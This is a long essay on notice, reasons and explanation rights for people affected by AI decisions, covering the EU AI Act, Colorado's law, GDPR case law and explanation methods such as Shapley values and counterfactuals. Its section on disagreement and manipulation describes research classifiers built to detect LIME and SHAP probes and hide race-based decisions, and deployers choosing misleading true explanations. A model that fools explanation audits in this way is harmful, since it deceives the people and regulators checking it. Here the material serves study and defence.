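The EU AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to inform people about their use. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at the workplace. Article 26(11) covers the systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. If a listed system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that they are subject to its use. Job applicants are not yet workers, so they depend on Article 26(11).

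Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts, will apply from 2 August 2028. Until the rules take effect, people in the EU must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

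Article 26(11) also requires little of the deployer. It must disclose that a system is in use, but it need not send a notice after a particular decision, and the article does not mention a reference number, a deadline or a place to complain. A recital adds that the deployer should explain the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not legally binding. One line on the original application form might therefore satisfy the article, though it would be of little use to a claimant whose payments stop three years later.

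Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority enforces the Act, but the article gives it no power to restart a benefit. A person who wants the decision changed needs another route, usually under national administrative law.

### Colorado's law and draft rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes closer to what a complainant needs. It replaces an earlier AI act that never took effect, and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers technology whose output "materially influences" a decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits.

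Before using the technology, the deployer must give a clear notice, but a prominent public posting is enough. The more useful duty arises after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or the end of a service. Within thirty days the deployer must send:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it;
- a simple way to request further information, including the system's name, version number and developer, and the sources of the personal data;
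- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and to seek human review, and how to use them.

California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if the business uses the output without human involvement. If a manager with authority to decide analyses the score along with other relevant information, the decision falls outside California's rules. Colorado requires only that the score made a real difference to the decision.

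Colorado's law also has gaps. It covers public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", so it is unclear whether a claimant whose benefits were suspended because of a fraud score would receive the notice. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a person who receives no notice cannot sue over it. That person also may not know that there is anything to report.

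The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft of 11 August, would require the deployer to send the notice by two methods if it has two, and to state when the outcome takes effect. It would also require that people be able to request more information at any hour. In one example, an employer's system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer must notify the other 77.

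A revised draft of 6 October changed how a deployer decides whether it owes a notice. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

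Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, and the presumption would still apply to the decision. This is correct about causation, but the affected person cannot show what the reviewer relied on, whereas the deployer can record it. A missing notice can also deprive the person of the whole remedy, which is far worse than sending an unnecessary letter. A rebuttable presumption in favour of notice therefore seems reasonable.

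### Building the notice into the system

The hardest part is often detecting that a decision has been made, because a scoring model only produces a number and the effect happens elsewhere. In the welfare office, the model outputs 0.71 and a separate program stops the payments. If the office generates notices from the scoring software, it may miss suspensions that staff enter by hand after looking at a score.

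It is safer to have the consequence trigger the notice. Every stopped payment then produces a letter, and staff have to record a reason if they want to leave out the part about the score. The office can check for missing letters by comparing monthly counts. If the payment program shows 1,240 suspensions and the mailing system shows 1,198 letters, 42 people have not been notified. In light of SyRI, storing or sharing a flag should also trigger a notice. If the office delays notice to protect an investigation, it should record the reason and set a review date.

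Each decision needs its own identifier, which the office prints on the letter and attaches to the inputs, the software version, staff actions and any later complaint. A case number for the person is not enough, because if the office suspends someone twice in a year and they complain about the second suspension, the reviewer could open the file on the first. Neither Article 26 of the AI Act nor the Colorado law requires such an identifier, but the later stages of a challenge are much harder to connect without one.

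The letter also has to describe the part AI played in this decision. In the Colorado draft's examples, an automated system was the "sole basis" for a security deposit, two human reviewers checked a promotion recommendation, and an employer gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. A stock sentence such as "we may use automated tools" cannot convey these differences. The description has to come from a log that shows whether an official saw the score and could depart from it. Under the August draft, a deployer that cannot explain how the system influenced the decision has not complied.

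Finally, the letter must name the body that takes complaints and give its contact details and the deadline. It should also state whether payments resume while the complaint is pending. The Colorado draft treats notice as given when the deployer sends it to the last known address. Sending is easy to log, but the claimant in the example has just moved house, so the letter could go to the old address and the time to appeal could run out before the claimant sees it. The office can reduce this risk by sending the notice through a second channel, tracking returned mail and accepting late complaints from people the letter did not reach.

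All of this is routine for a single recorded decision, since banks and benefit offices already send millions of individual letters. It becomes expensive when several suppliers' tools feed one human decision and nobody logs which ones the official consulted. A notice can meet every requirement so far and still be useless if it gives no grounds. In *Making review rights usable* (Contestability, 2026), a comment on the Colorado draft, Kerry Thornhill writes that a right to human review needs more than "an invitation to appeal".

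### People who never see the offer

A notice tells a person about an event, but some of the most consequential uses of AI provide neither an event to report nor a person to notify. Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing post online, and the advertising system shows it mostly to younger users. An older nurse who never sees the advert doesn't apply, so she never receives a refusal. The system may have passed her over in thousands of choices about which advert to put on a page. Notifying her of each one would mean sending her thousands of messages, nearly all about things she did not want.

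Colorado's law does not cover this case, because it excludes decisions about advertising, marketing and search. The EU's AI Act lists systems intended for placing targeted job adverts as high-risk, so Article 26(11) will presumably apply to them from December 2027. The article's wording leaves unclear whether a person who was never shown the advert is "subject to" the system. Even if she is, the hospital has no way to contact her, so she could expect at most a general notice on the platform.

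Individual notice is more feasible where the person has already submitted something to the system. A job site can identify who uploaded a CV, and could tell each candidate how many searches matched their profile and how often recruiters saw it. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they restrict the visibility of a user's post, including by demoting it, because they consider it illegal or against their terms. In 2024, an Amsterdam court held that X had breached this article in its handling of a hidden restriction on the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher.

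The surveillance cases suggest a better model for the nurse than notice. An equality body or regulator could accept complaints from anyone who suspects exclusion and search the delivery logs for patterns. EU equality law already supports this to some extent. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer's public statement that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin was direct discrimination, even without an identifiable victim.

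The measurements are also possible. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who saw an advert with those of the people eligible to see it. The system then adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. This can correct a skewed pattern, but the nurse cannot learn from it that she missed this particular post. No one can yet offer her an individual remedy for that, and probably no one could without tracking her much more closely.

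### How many people use the route

A deployer can follow every rule about notices and still run a complaints procedure that hardly anyone uses. The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to show that a remedy works in practice, so figures on its use are relevant evidence. The largest collection of these figures covers content moderation and health insurance.

The Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge moderation decisions. The platform must disclose in its Article 17 statement whether it used automated means and how the user can seek redress. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to run a free internal complaint system, open for at least six months after each decision. They may not decide these complaints solely by automated means. Under Article 21, the user can then turn to a certified dispute settlement body. This body cannot bind the platform,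 so it would fail the test in *Silver* on its own, but the user can still go to court.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiles the figures that US health insurers report to the government. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) covers private plans for older and disabled people. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) covers plans that individuals buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

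| Procedure and period | Decisions people could challenge | Share or number challenged | Reversed, among those challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal complaints in the EU, from 2024 (European Commission, early 2026) | Billions a year | About 165 million in total | About 30% |
| Medicare Advantage, refusals to approve care in advance, 2023 (KFF) | 3.2 million full or partial denials | 11.7% | 81.7%, fully or partly |
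| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2023 (KFF) | 73 million denials | Under 1% | 44% |

None of these totals separates decisions that involved AI from the rest. Platforms record the use of automation in each statement of reasons, so they could publish separate reversal rates for automated and human decisions. The insurance data do not include this information. The figures therefore show how people use large-scale complaint procedures, but not how often AI is wrong.

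Results from the dispute settlement bodies need similar care in interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body certified by Ireland's regulator, reported in 2025 that more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. But many of these were default decisions, which the centre issued because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. They are evidence of poor cooperation, but are of little use in judging whether the original moderation was right.

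### What a reversal rate can and cannot prove

The Medicare Advantage figures do not establish that about 80% of the denials were wrong. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed against the insurer in 2023, make a similar inference about an AI algorithm, nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They allege that it has an error rate of 90% because more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

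If both allegations are true, appeals have overturned about 0.18% of the denials. The two numbers don't show how many of the remaining 99.8% were wrong. The Medicare Advantage data leave the error rate almost as uncertain. People appealed 11.7% of denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those, which is 9.6% of all denials. The share of all denials that should be overturned is therefore between 9.6%, if every unappealed denial was correct, and 97.9%, if every one was wrong.

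The patients who appeal are not a random sample, so the denials they challenge may contain more or fewer errors than the rest. Patients may appeal mainly when the mistake is obvious or when a doctor offers to help, in which case the unchallenged denials would contain fewer errors. But the patients who are too ill, too poor or too confused to appeal may also be the ones the insurer has treated worst. A reversal also does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. The patient may have sent a missing document, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment.

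A low appeal rate may mean that the decisions are good, or that the decision letters are unclear and the appeal procedure is exhausting, so it does not show that people are satisfied.

A deployer can settle the matter by drawing a random sample of unchallenged decisions and having qualified staff re-examine them without seeing the original outcome. If *a* is the share of decisions that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *s* the share of sampled decisions that turn out to be wrong, the overall error rate is roughly

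*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*,

as long as reversals on appeal reflect real errors. Suppose a Medicare Advantage insurer with average figures sampled 400 unchallenged denials and found 40 to be wrong. Then *s* would be 10%, give or take three percentage points, and the overall error rate about 18%.

The welfare office could do the same with a few hundred suspensions a year. This would require staff time and intact records, but no new technology. The sample would also identify people who had a valid complaint but never made one, and the office could restore their payments without waiting for an appeal.

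## What reasons the law requires

European courts treat reasons as part of the remedy. If a letter announces a suspension and says where to complain but gives no reasons, the claimant has to guess what to complain about. The leading cases involved a football trainer, a military officer and two visa applicants.

### Why courts require reasons

Georges Heylens held a Belgian diploma and trained the football team in Lille. The French ministry refused to recognise his diploma as equivalent to the French one, relying on a committee opinion that contained no reasons. When he kept working, a French trainers' union brought criminal proceedings against him. In *Heylens* (1987), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that such a refusal requires reasons, because a court cannot review whether the reasons are lawful without knowing them, and the person needs them to judge whether going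 to court is worthwhile. The authority may state them in the decision or later, on request.

The duty in *Heylens* covers final decisions but not preparatory opinions, so a welfare office might argue that a fraud score is only preparatory. That argument is weak where the score triggers the suspension, because the office then has no other reasons to give.

In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), the CJEU considered two visa refusals that the Netherlands had issued because another EU state objected to each applicant. The refusal form had a box ticked for threats to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations, but named neither the objecting state nor the particular threat. The Court held that the refusal must identify the state and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate, and the authority to contact about remedies in that state. It was interpreting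 the EU's visa rules in light of Article 47 of the Charter, so the ruling does not govern welfare decisions. But a welfare office that writes "our software flagged your claim" is doing much the same as the Dutch authorities did, because it relies on an objection from another source without giving the specific ground.

Reasons that arrive too late to use in an appeal can be as bad as none. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), an air force officer convicted of disclosing military secrets had five days to appeal on points of law, but received the full record of the judgment only weeks later. The Greek Court of Cassation dismissed his appeal as too vague, and he could not add to it. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to a fair trial, because courts must state their grounds clearly enough for a person to use a right of appeal effectively.

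An office could cause the same problem unintentionally. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to answer a request for information and can extend this by two more months. If the time limit for appealing is also a month, the claimant may have to appeal before learning why the payments stopped. The office can avoid this by giving the reasons in the first letter, or by starting the appeal period on the day it supplies them. The second option may need a change in the law.

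Reasons can be brief, and a suspension letter need not be as detailed as a judgment. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the Strasbourg court said that the extent of a court's duty to give reasons varies with the nature of the decision, and that courts need not answer every argument in detail.

### A refused phone contract

The most important ruling on reasons for automated decisions is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

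CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which applies at least to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The company went to court, claiming that the information was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The decision became final.

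The company had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit. Because that score contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain, she could hardly contest the refusal. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the 2019 decision. The city replied that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing further, and CK sued again.

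The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

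The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it reached. The court relied mainly on the right's purpose, reasoning that people cannot properly use Article 22 to contest certain automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it in 2017, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) still describes the GDPR's articles as granting information about automated decision-making without a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

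The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. It must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. These requirements apply even if the system is complex.

Supplying a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, therefore does not discharge the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to act on. The expert's list would have given CK too much to check and perhaps too little that she could understand. The Court did not say that a formula must always stay secret, and a judge or an expert witness may well need it.

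The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For the suspended benefit, the office could write: "If your recorded income had matched your declared income, your score would have been 0.41 and your payments would have continued."

The office could also write that the payments would have continued if the claimant had not moved house. That is also true, because without the 0.15 added for the new address the score would be 0.56, below the cut-off of 0.65. But the claimant did move, so the sentence gives them nothing to dispute. Both sentences fit the Court's example, but only the one about income serves the purpose for which the Court recognised the right. On the better reading, an office that sent only the sentence about the move would not have complied.

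The Court distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to see the data. The general right of access in Article 15 already entitles people to see their personal data and check that they are correct. If the company had made a different, unfavourable profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. The company also had to explain how it reached the actual result if that differed from the one it had sent her. A deployer that keeps only the latest score, or recalculates one when a request comes in, may be unable to provide the original profile or explain the original result.

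### When the provider pleads a trade secret

Austrian law denied access, as a rule, when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it the person receives. The judgment also repeats the GDPR's statement that these considerations should not result in a refusal to provide all information. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted would go through the same procedure.

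Under the ruling, the party that benefits from secrecy no longer decides whether it applies. The ruling does not settle how much must be disclosed, so CK could still have received less information than the judge saw. It also sets no timetable, and if each disputed request takes a regulator several months, a company may gain from claiming secrecy even when it expects to lose.

A deployer must be able to produce the information before anyone can weigh it. If the welfare office rents its fraud model under a contract that bars it from seeing how the score is built, it can neither explain the score nor submit the details to a regulator. The Court did not discuss procurement, but it is reasonable to infer that public bodies should not sign such contracts. A clause obliging the provider to supply the breakdown of any individual score on demand costs little to include in a new contract but may be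 expensive to add to a running one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right focuses on solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. The CJEU narrowed the gap in *SCHUFA* (2023) by treating a credit score as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. But if a caseworker really considers the file as well as the score, Article 15(1)(h) may give the claimant nothing beyond the data.

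Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant for this case. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are excepted.
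- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The test is what the person considers, so they need not prove harm before asking.

Annex III covers reducing and revoking public benefits as well as assessing eligibility, so a fraud score that stops a benefit very probably qualifies. A recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article itself does not contain that word, but deployers will no doubt rely on it to argue that the score was one factor among many.

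The right also has two limits. EU or national law may make exceptions, which matters most for policing and migration. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for a solely automated decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system, including those a person takes |
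| Who must explain | The controller, which may be the company that produced the score | The deployer |
| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Role of the system and main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | Authority or court decides case by case | No procedure of its own |
| In the benefit case | Applies if the score alone stops the payments | Applies if a caseworker decides using the score |

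Dirutigliano and Baldini call Article 86 a "full-fledged" right to explanation, unlike the GDPR's. The difference looks smaller since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The GDPR may now require a fuller explanation, because the "main elements" required by Article 86 could be a few lines about income and eligibility, with nothing on how the score was produced. But Article 86 has a wider reach, and it puts the duty on the organisation that the claimant is dealing with.

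It is less clear than it should be when the right begins. The Digital Omnibus amendment, as the Commission proposed it, postponed the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set duties for their providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so under that proposal it still started in August 2026. But it applies to high-risk systems, and their legal definition does not apply until December 2027. A claimant who invoked Article 86 before then would face the objection that the definition does not yet apply, and should rely on the GDPR and national administrative law instead.

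Older systems may be exempt for longer. As adopted in 2024, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly, though it required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A welfare office's existing fraud model could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years.

### Do these rights achieve much?

CK won her case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the result in February 2025, over a contract worth €10 a month. Even then, the CJEU only interpreted the law. The national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would persist that long, but her case produced a ruling that binds other national courts facing the same issue. The next applicant should therefore not need five years to establish what "meaningful" means,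 though they may still need years to get a company to comply.

Douglas (2025) makes another, more technical criticism in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, arguing that explanations produced after the event for complex models only approximate how the model reached its output. Because these explanations may be wrong or earn undeserved trust, Douglas considers them too unreliable to justify overturning an unfair decision. Douglas concludes that the right to explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to interpret, and that fully automated decisions should be limited to these models.

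If Douglas is right about the methods, the deployer bears the legal consequence. The CJEU requires an account of what was "actually applied" and does not accept complexity as an excuse, so a plausible guess about how the model works does not meet that requirement. That comes close to Douglas's own recommendation, although no court has yet forbidden a model on this ground. The objection is also weaker when the error is in the data. The claimant with the duplicate employer record needs to see two income figures and their sources, which the office can supply however opaque the model is.

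Edwards and Veale objected more broadly in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. Individuals mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use it, so the right can leave them policing a system that regulators ought to control. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not reduce this burden, since CK had to ask, complain and sue. Article 86 also depends on a request.

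The best reply is that people can act together. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, recalls that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to drivers, some of whom had lost their accounts. A union and a data rights group had supported the case. Comparing the explanations given to fifty drivers can expose a rule, even if each reveals little by itself. Even *A Procedural Sedative*, whose title describes the GDPR's right to an explanation, counts that right among the most important remedies individuals have for contesting AI.

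Still, the critics are right that legislators have sometimes treated explanation as the whole remedy. An explanation does not restore a claimant's payments, and its value depends on whether the claimant can then get the evidence and reach someone with the power to change the decision.

### Proposed limits on access requests

Requests for access to personal data may soon become easier to refuse. At present an organisation can refuse a request, or charge for it, only if it can demonstrate that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The person does not have to say why they want the data. In *FT (Copies of medical records)* (2023), the CJEU upheld a patient's right to a free first copy of dental records even though the patient wanted them for a possible malpractice claim.

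In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this in the data part of its Digital Omnibus package. Organisations could refuse a request, or charge for it, where a person abuses GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A commentary on Mondaq notes that the organisation would still bear the burden of proof, but that a recital would lower the standard required to a "reasonable level". EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination.

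On one view, a claimant who requests data to win a benefit appeal has another purpose of this kind. The proposal refers to abuse, and preparing an appeal is hardly abuse. But an office that wants to delay could raise the argument, and the claimant would have to contest it while still needing to pay rent.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but that the Council's press release does not specify how far this goes. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only then, so the present rules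 continue to apply.

The Commission also wanted to change Article 22, on which the right to an explanation depends, from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. An early Council draft appeared to drop that change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

### What adequate reasons contain

No statute or judgment sets out a complete list of the reasons required for AI decisions. The list below combines the CJEU's rulings with inferences from them, and applies to the claimant who scored 0.71. When a score is the sum of four numbers, every item is routine to provide once the office stores the breakdown. The source of the data is usually the hardest to provide, because records that pass between agencies often lose the label showing where they came from.

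If the office fears that disclosing the exact weights would help people evade detection, it could withhold them at first, much as *Ligue des droits humains* allowed for passenger screening criteria.

- The data used and their source. "You declared €900 for March. Our records show €1,800, from two employer entries of €900 each." A claimant with one job will spot the duplicate at once. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the office to make clear which data it used, and the general right of access covers the figures and any available information about their source.
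- The rule or threshold applied. "We suspend payments when a fraud score reaches 0.65. Yours was 0.71, and the income difference added 0.30." The CJEU requires the principles actually applied, in plain terms. The exact figures go beyond anything it has expressly demanded.
- The weight of the score in the decision. "The score was the only reason for the suspension." Article 86 will require the deployer to explain the system's role. Under the GDPR, this sentence also tells the claimant that the decision was solely automated, and so which rights apply.
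- The human part. "No member of staff looked at your file before the payments stopped." If a caseworker did look, the letter should say what they checked and whether they could have decided otherwise. This follows fairly directly from the wording of Article 86, but no court has yet spelled it out.
- What would count as an error. "The decision is wrong if we have counted the same wages twice, used another person's record or entered the wrong month. A payslip for March is enough to show this." This is an inference from *Heylens*, since a person who does not know what would change the decision can hardly judge whether to challenge it.

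## Whether explanation methods can supply those reasons

The welfare office's fraud score is a sum of four numbers, so anyone who has the breakdown can see where the 0.71 came from. Many other models combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow line by line, and a deployer needs an explanation method to give reasons for their outputs. The three main methods are to use a model simple enough to read, to divide the score among the inputs (feature attribution), or to look for a change in the inputs that would have altered the outcome (a counterfactual). All three can be applied by hand to the suspended benefit, but none of them reveals that the employer record is false.

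### A model simple enough to read

For some models, the explanation is the model itself, written out. To check the office's score, the claimant adds 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.06 and compares the total with the cut-off of 0.65. Anyone with the list can do this, and may notice things the letter left out. For instance, the score without the late form would be exactly 0.65, which still reaches the cut-off, so the late form made no difference to the outcome.

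Short decision trees are just as easy to follow, because a few yes-or-no questions lead to a decision. They are not always less accurate than more complex models, though people often assume they are. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained two trees on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. One could ask at most three questions per applicant and got 73.0% of the test cases right. The other grew to 16 levels and got 68.0% right. It also turned down 26.4% of the creditworthy applicants, against 7.1% for the short tree. This is weak evidence for simple models, since the deep tree was meant as an example of overfitting, and approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.

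A clear rule can still be wrong about a person. The short tree rejected one applicant because of the state of their current account and a loan term above 31.5 months, but that applicant was a good risk. In the benefit case, the rule shows that the system added 0.30 for an income mismatch, but not how the second €900 got into the file.

### Feature attribution

The best-known form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team whose members contribute unequally. Here the members are the factors in the claimant's file, and the winnings are the points that lift the score above its base. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the factors in the set *S* are present, and *n* the number of factors. The share of factor *i* is

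*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the amount the factor adds when it joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that the result is the factor's average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could join.

The claimant has three factors, which can be added in six orders. Because the score is a sum, the mismatch adds 0.30 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The values for the move and the late form are 0.15 and 0.06.

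This ranking helps the claimant because it puts the mismatch first, and someone who knows they declared their wages correctly would start there. But the calculation takes the recorded figures as given, so it would produce the same 0.30 if the claimant really did have a second job.

The ranking can also change even when the effect of correcting the record stays the same. Suppose the system added the 0.30 only when a mismatch coincided with a recent move. The score would still be 0.71, and correcting the employer record would still lower it to 0.41. But the formula would split the 0.30 equally between the two factors, giving the move 0.30 in total and the mismatch 0.15, so the false record would drop to second place.

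With 20 factors there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. LIME, another common attribution method, creates artificial variations of the person's data and fits a simple linear model to the scores those variations receive.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the usual definition as an optimisation problem:

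minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the person's data, *x*′ an altered version, *f* the decision and *d* a measure of the distance between the two. The method searches for the smallest change to the data that gives the other result.

Six of the seven ways to remove one or more of the claimant's three factors restore the payments. Removing only the late form does not. If *d* measures how many points a change takes off the score, the smallest change that restores the payments is removing the address. This takes off 0.15 and leaves 0.56, while removing the mismatch takes off twice as much. The letter would therefore name the move, which is true but directs the claimant away from the false record.

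A different distance measure *d* can produce a different explanation. If *d* counts the inputs changed, the move and the mismatch tie, and a programmer's tie-break rule determines which one the claimant is told about. No common distance measure favours the incorrect input, because the method has no information about which input is incorrect.

### Disagreement and manipulation

Attribution and the smallest-change search produce different explanations of the same decision. A single method can also produce different explanations, depending on what it is applied to. The Shapley values above divide the score, but an office could also apply the formula to the decision itself, counting a suspension as 1 and continued payment as 0. The payments stop only if the mismatch and the move are both present, so each gets one half and the late form gets nothing. Both calculations are correct, but the mismatch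 stands out only in the first.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods, applied to real models, often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the score. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work.

A dishonest provider could go further and design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race, yet LIME and the Shapley-based tool SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. Both tools probe a model with artificial variations of a person's data, which often look unlike any real record. The classifiers detected these variations and applied a harmless rule to them, but still judged real people by race. In 2021, Slack and others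 trained models for which a tiny edit to a person's data made the counterfactual search return a much easier way to get approved. These experiments show that manipulation is possible, but not that any provider has done it.

An organisation can also mislead without tampering, by choosing which true explanation to give. Huang and Grote (2026) call this risk "explanation hacking" in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, taking the term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is. Still, a case with only three factors gives the office six true counterfactuals to choose from, only one of which mentions the mismatch alone. An easy safeguard would be to set the method, the baseline and the distance measure before any complaint arrives, and record them.

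### What an explanation can prove

An honest and accurate explanation may still not show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing what is true of the person, what accurate data about them would justify, and what the system decided. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of fraud for people with data *x*, and *τ* the cut-off the office has chosen. Accurate data justify a suspension if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. The actual decision relies on an estimate of *p* and on the data the office has on file, and either can be wrong.

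They call a decision "normatively contestable" if it gets the truth about the person wrong, for instance by treating an honest claimant as a fraudster. It is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from what accurate data would justify. Two weaker levels require only that the model make a wrong decision, or an inaccurate estimate, somewhere among people with similar data. Three of their theorems show that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which finds conditions sufficient to keep the model's decision the same) can establish only these weaker kinds of error, even when a person combines the explanations with correct common sense about how decisions ought to behave.

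For example, the deep tree rejected one German credit applicant's request for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get, so the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the rejection at 1,344. The paper's counterexamples show that this can happen. In one, the cut-off is a 50% chance of repaying, and the model correctly rejects a person whose chance is 20% but wrongly approves people whose chance is just above 25%. The counterfactual reveals the wrong approval, but that is no reason to change the rejection.

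The paper then identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- **Incorrect data.** If the person proves that their true data differ from the recorded data, and the model would decide differently on the true data, the decision is epistemically contestable. This assumes that the model itself is sound, which an office that relies on the model can hardly deny.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Developers could usually have trained many other models that perform just as well. If 70 out of 100 such models would suspend a claimant and 30 would not, a model drawn at random from that pool has roughly a 30% chance, or more, of being wrong about that claimant.
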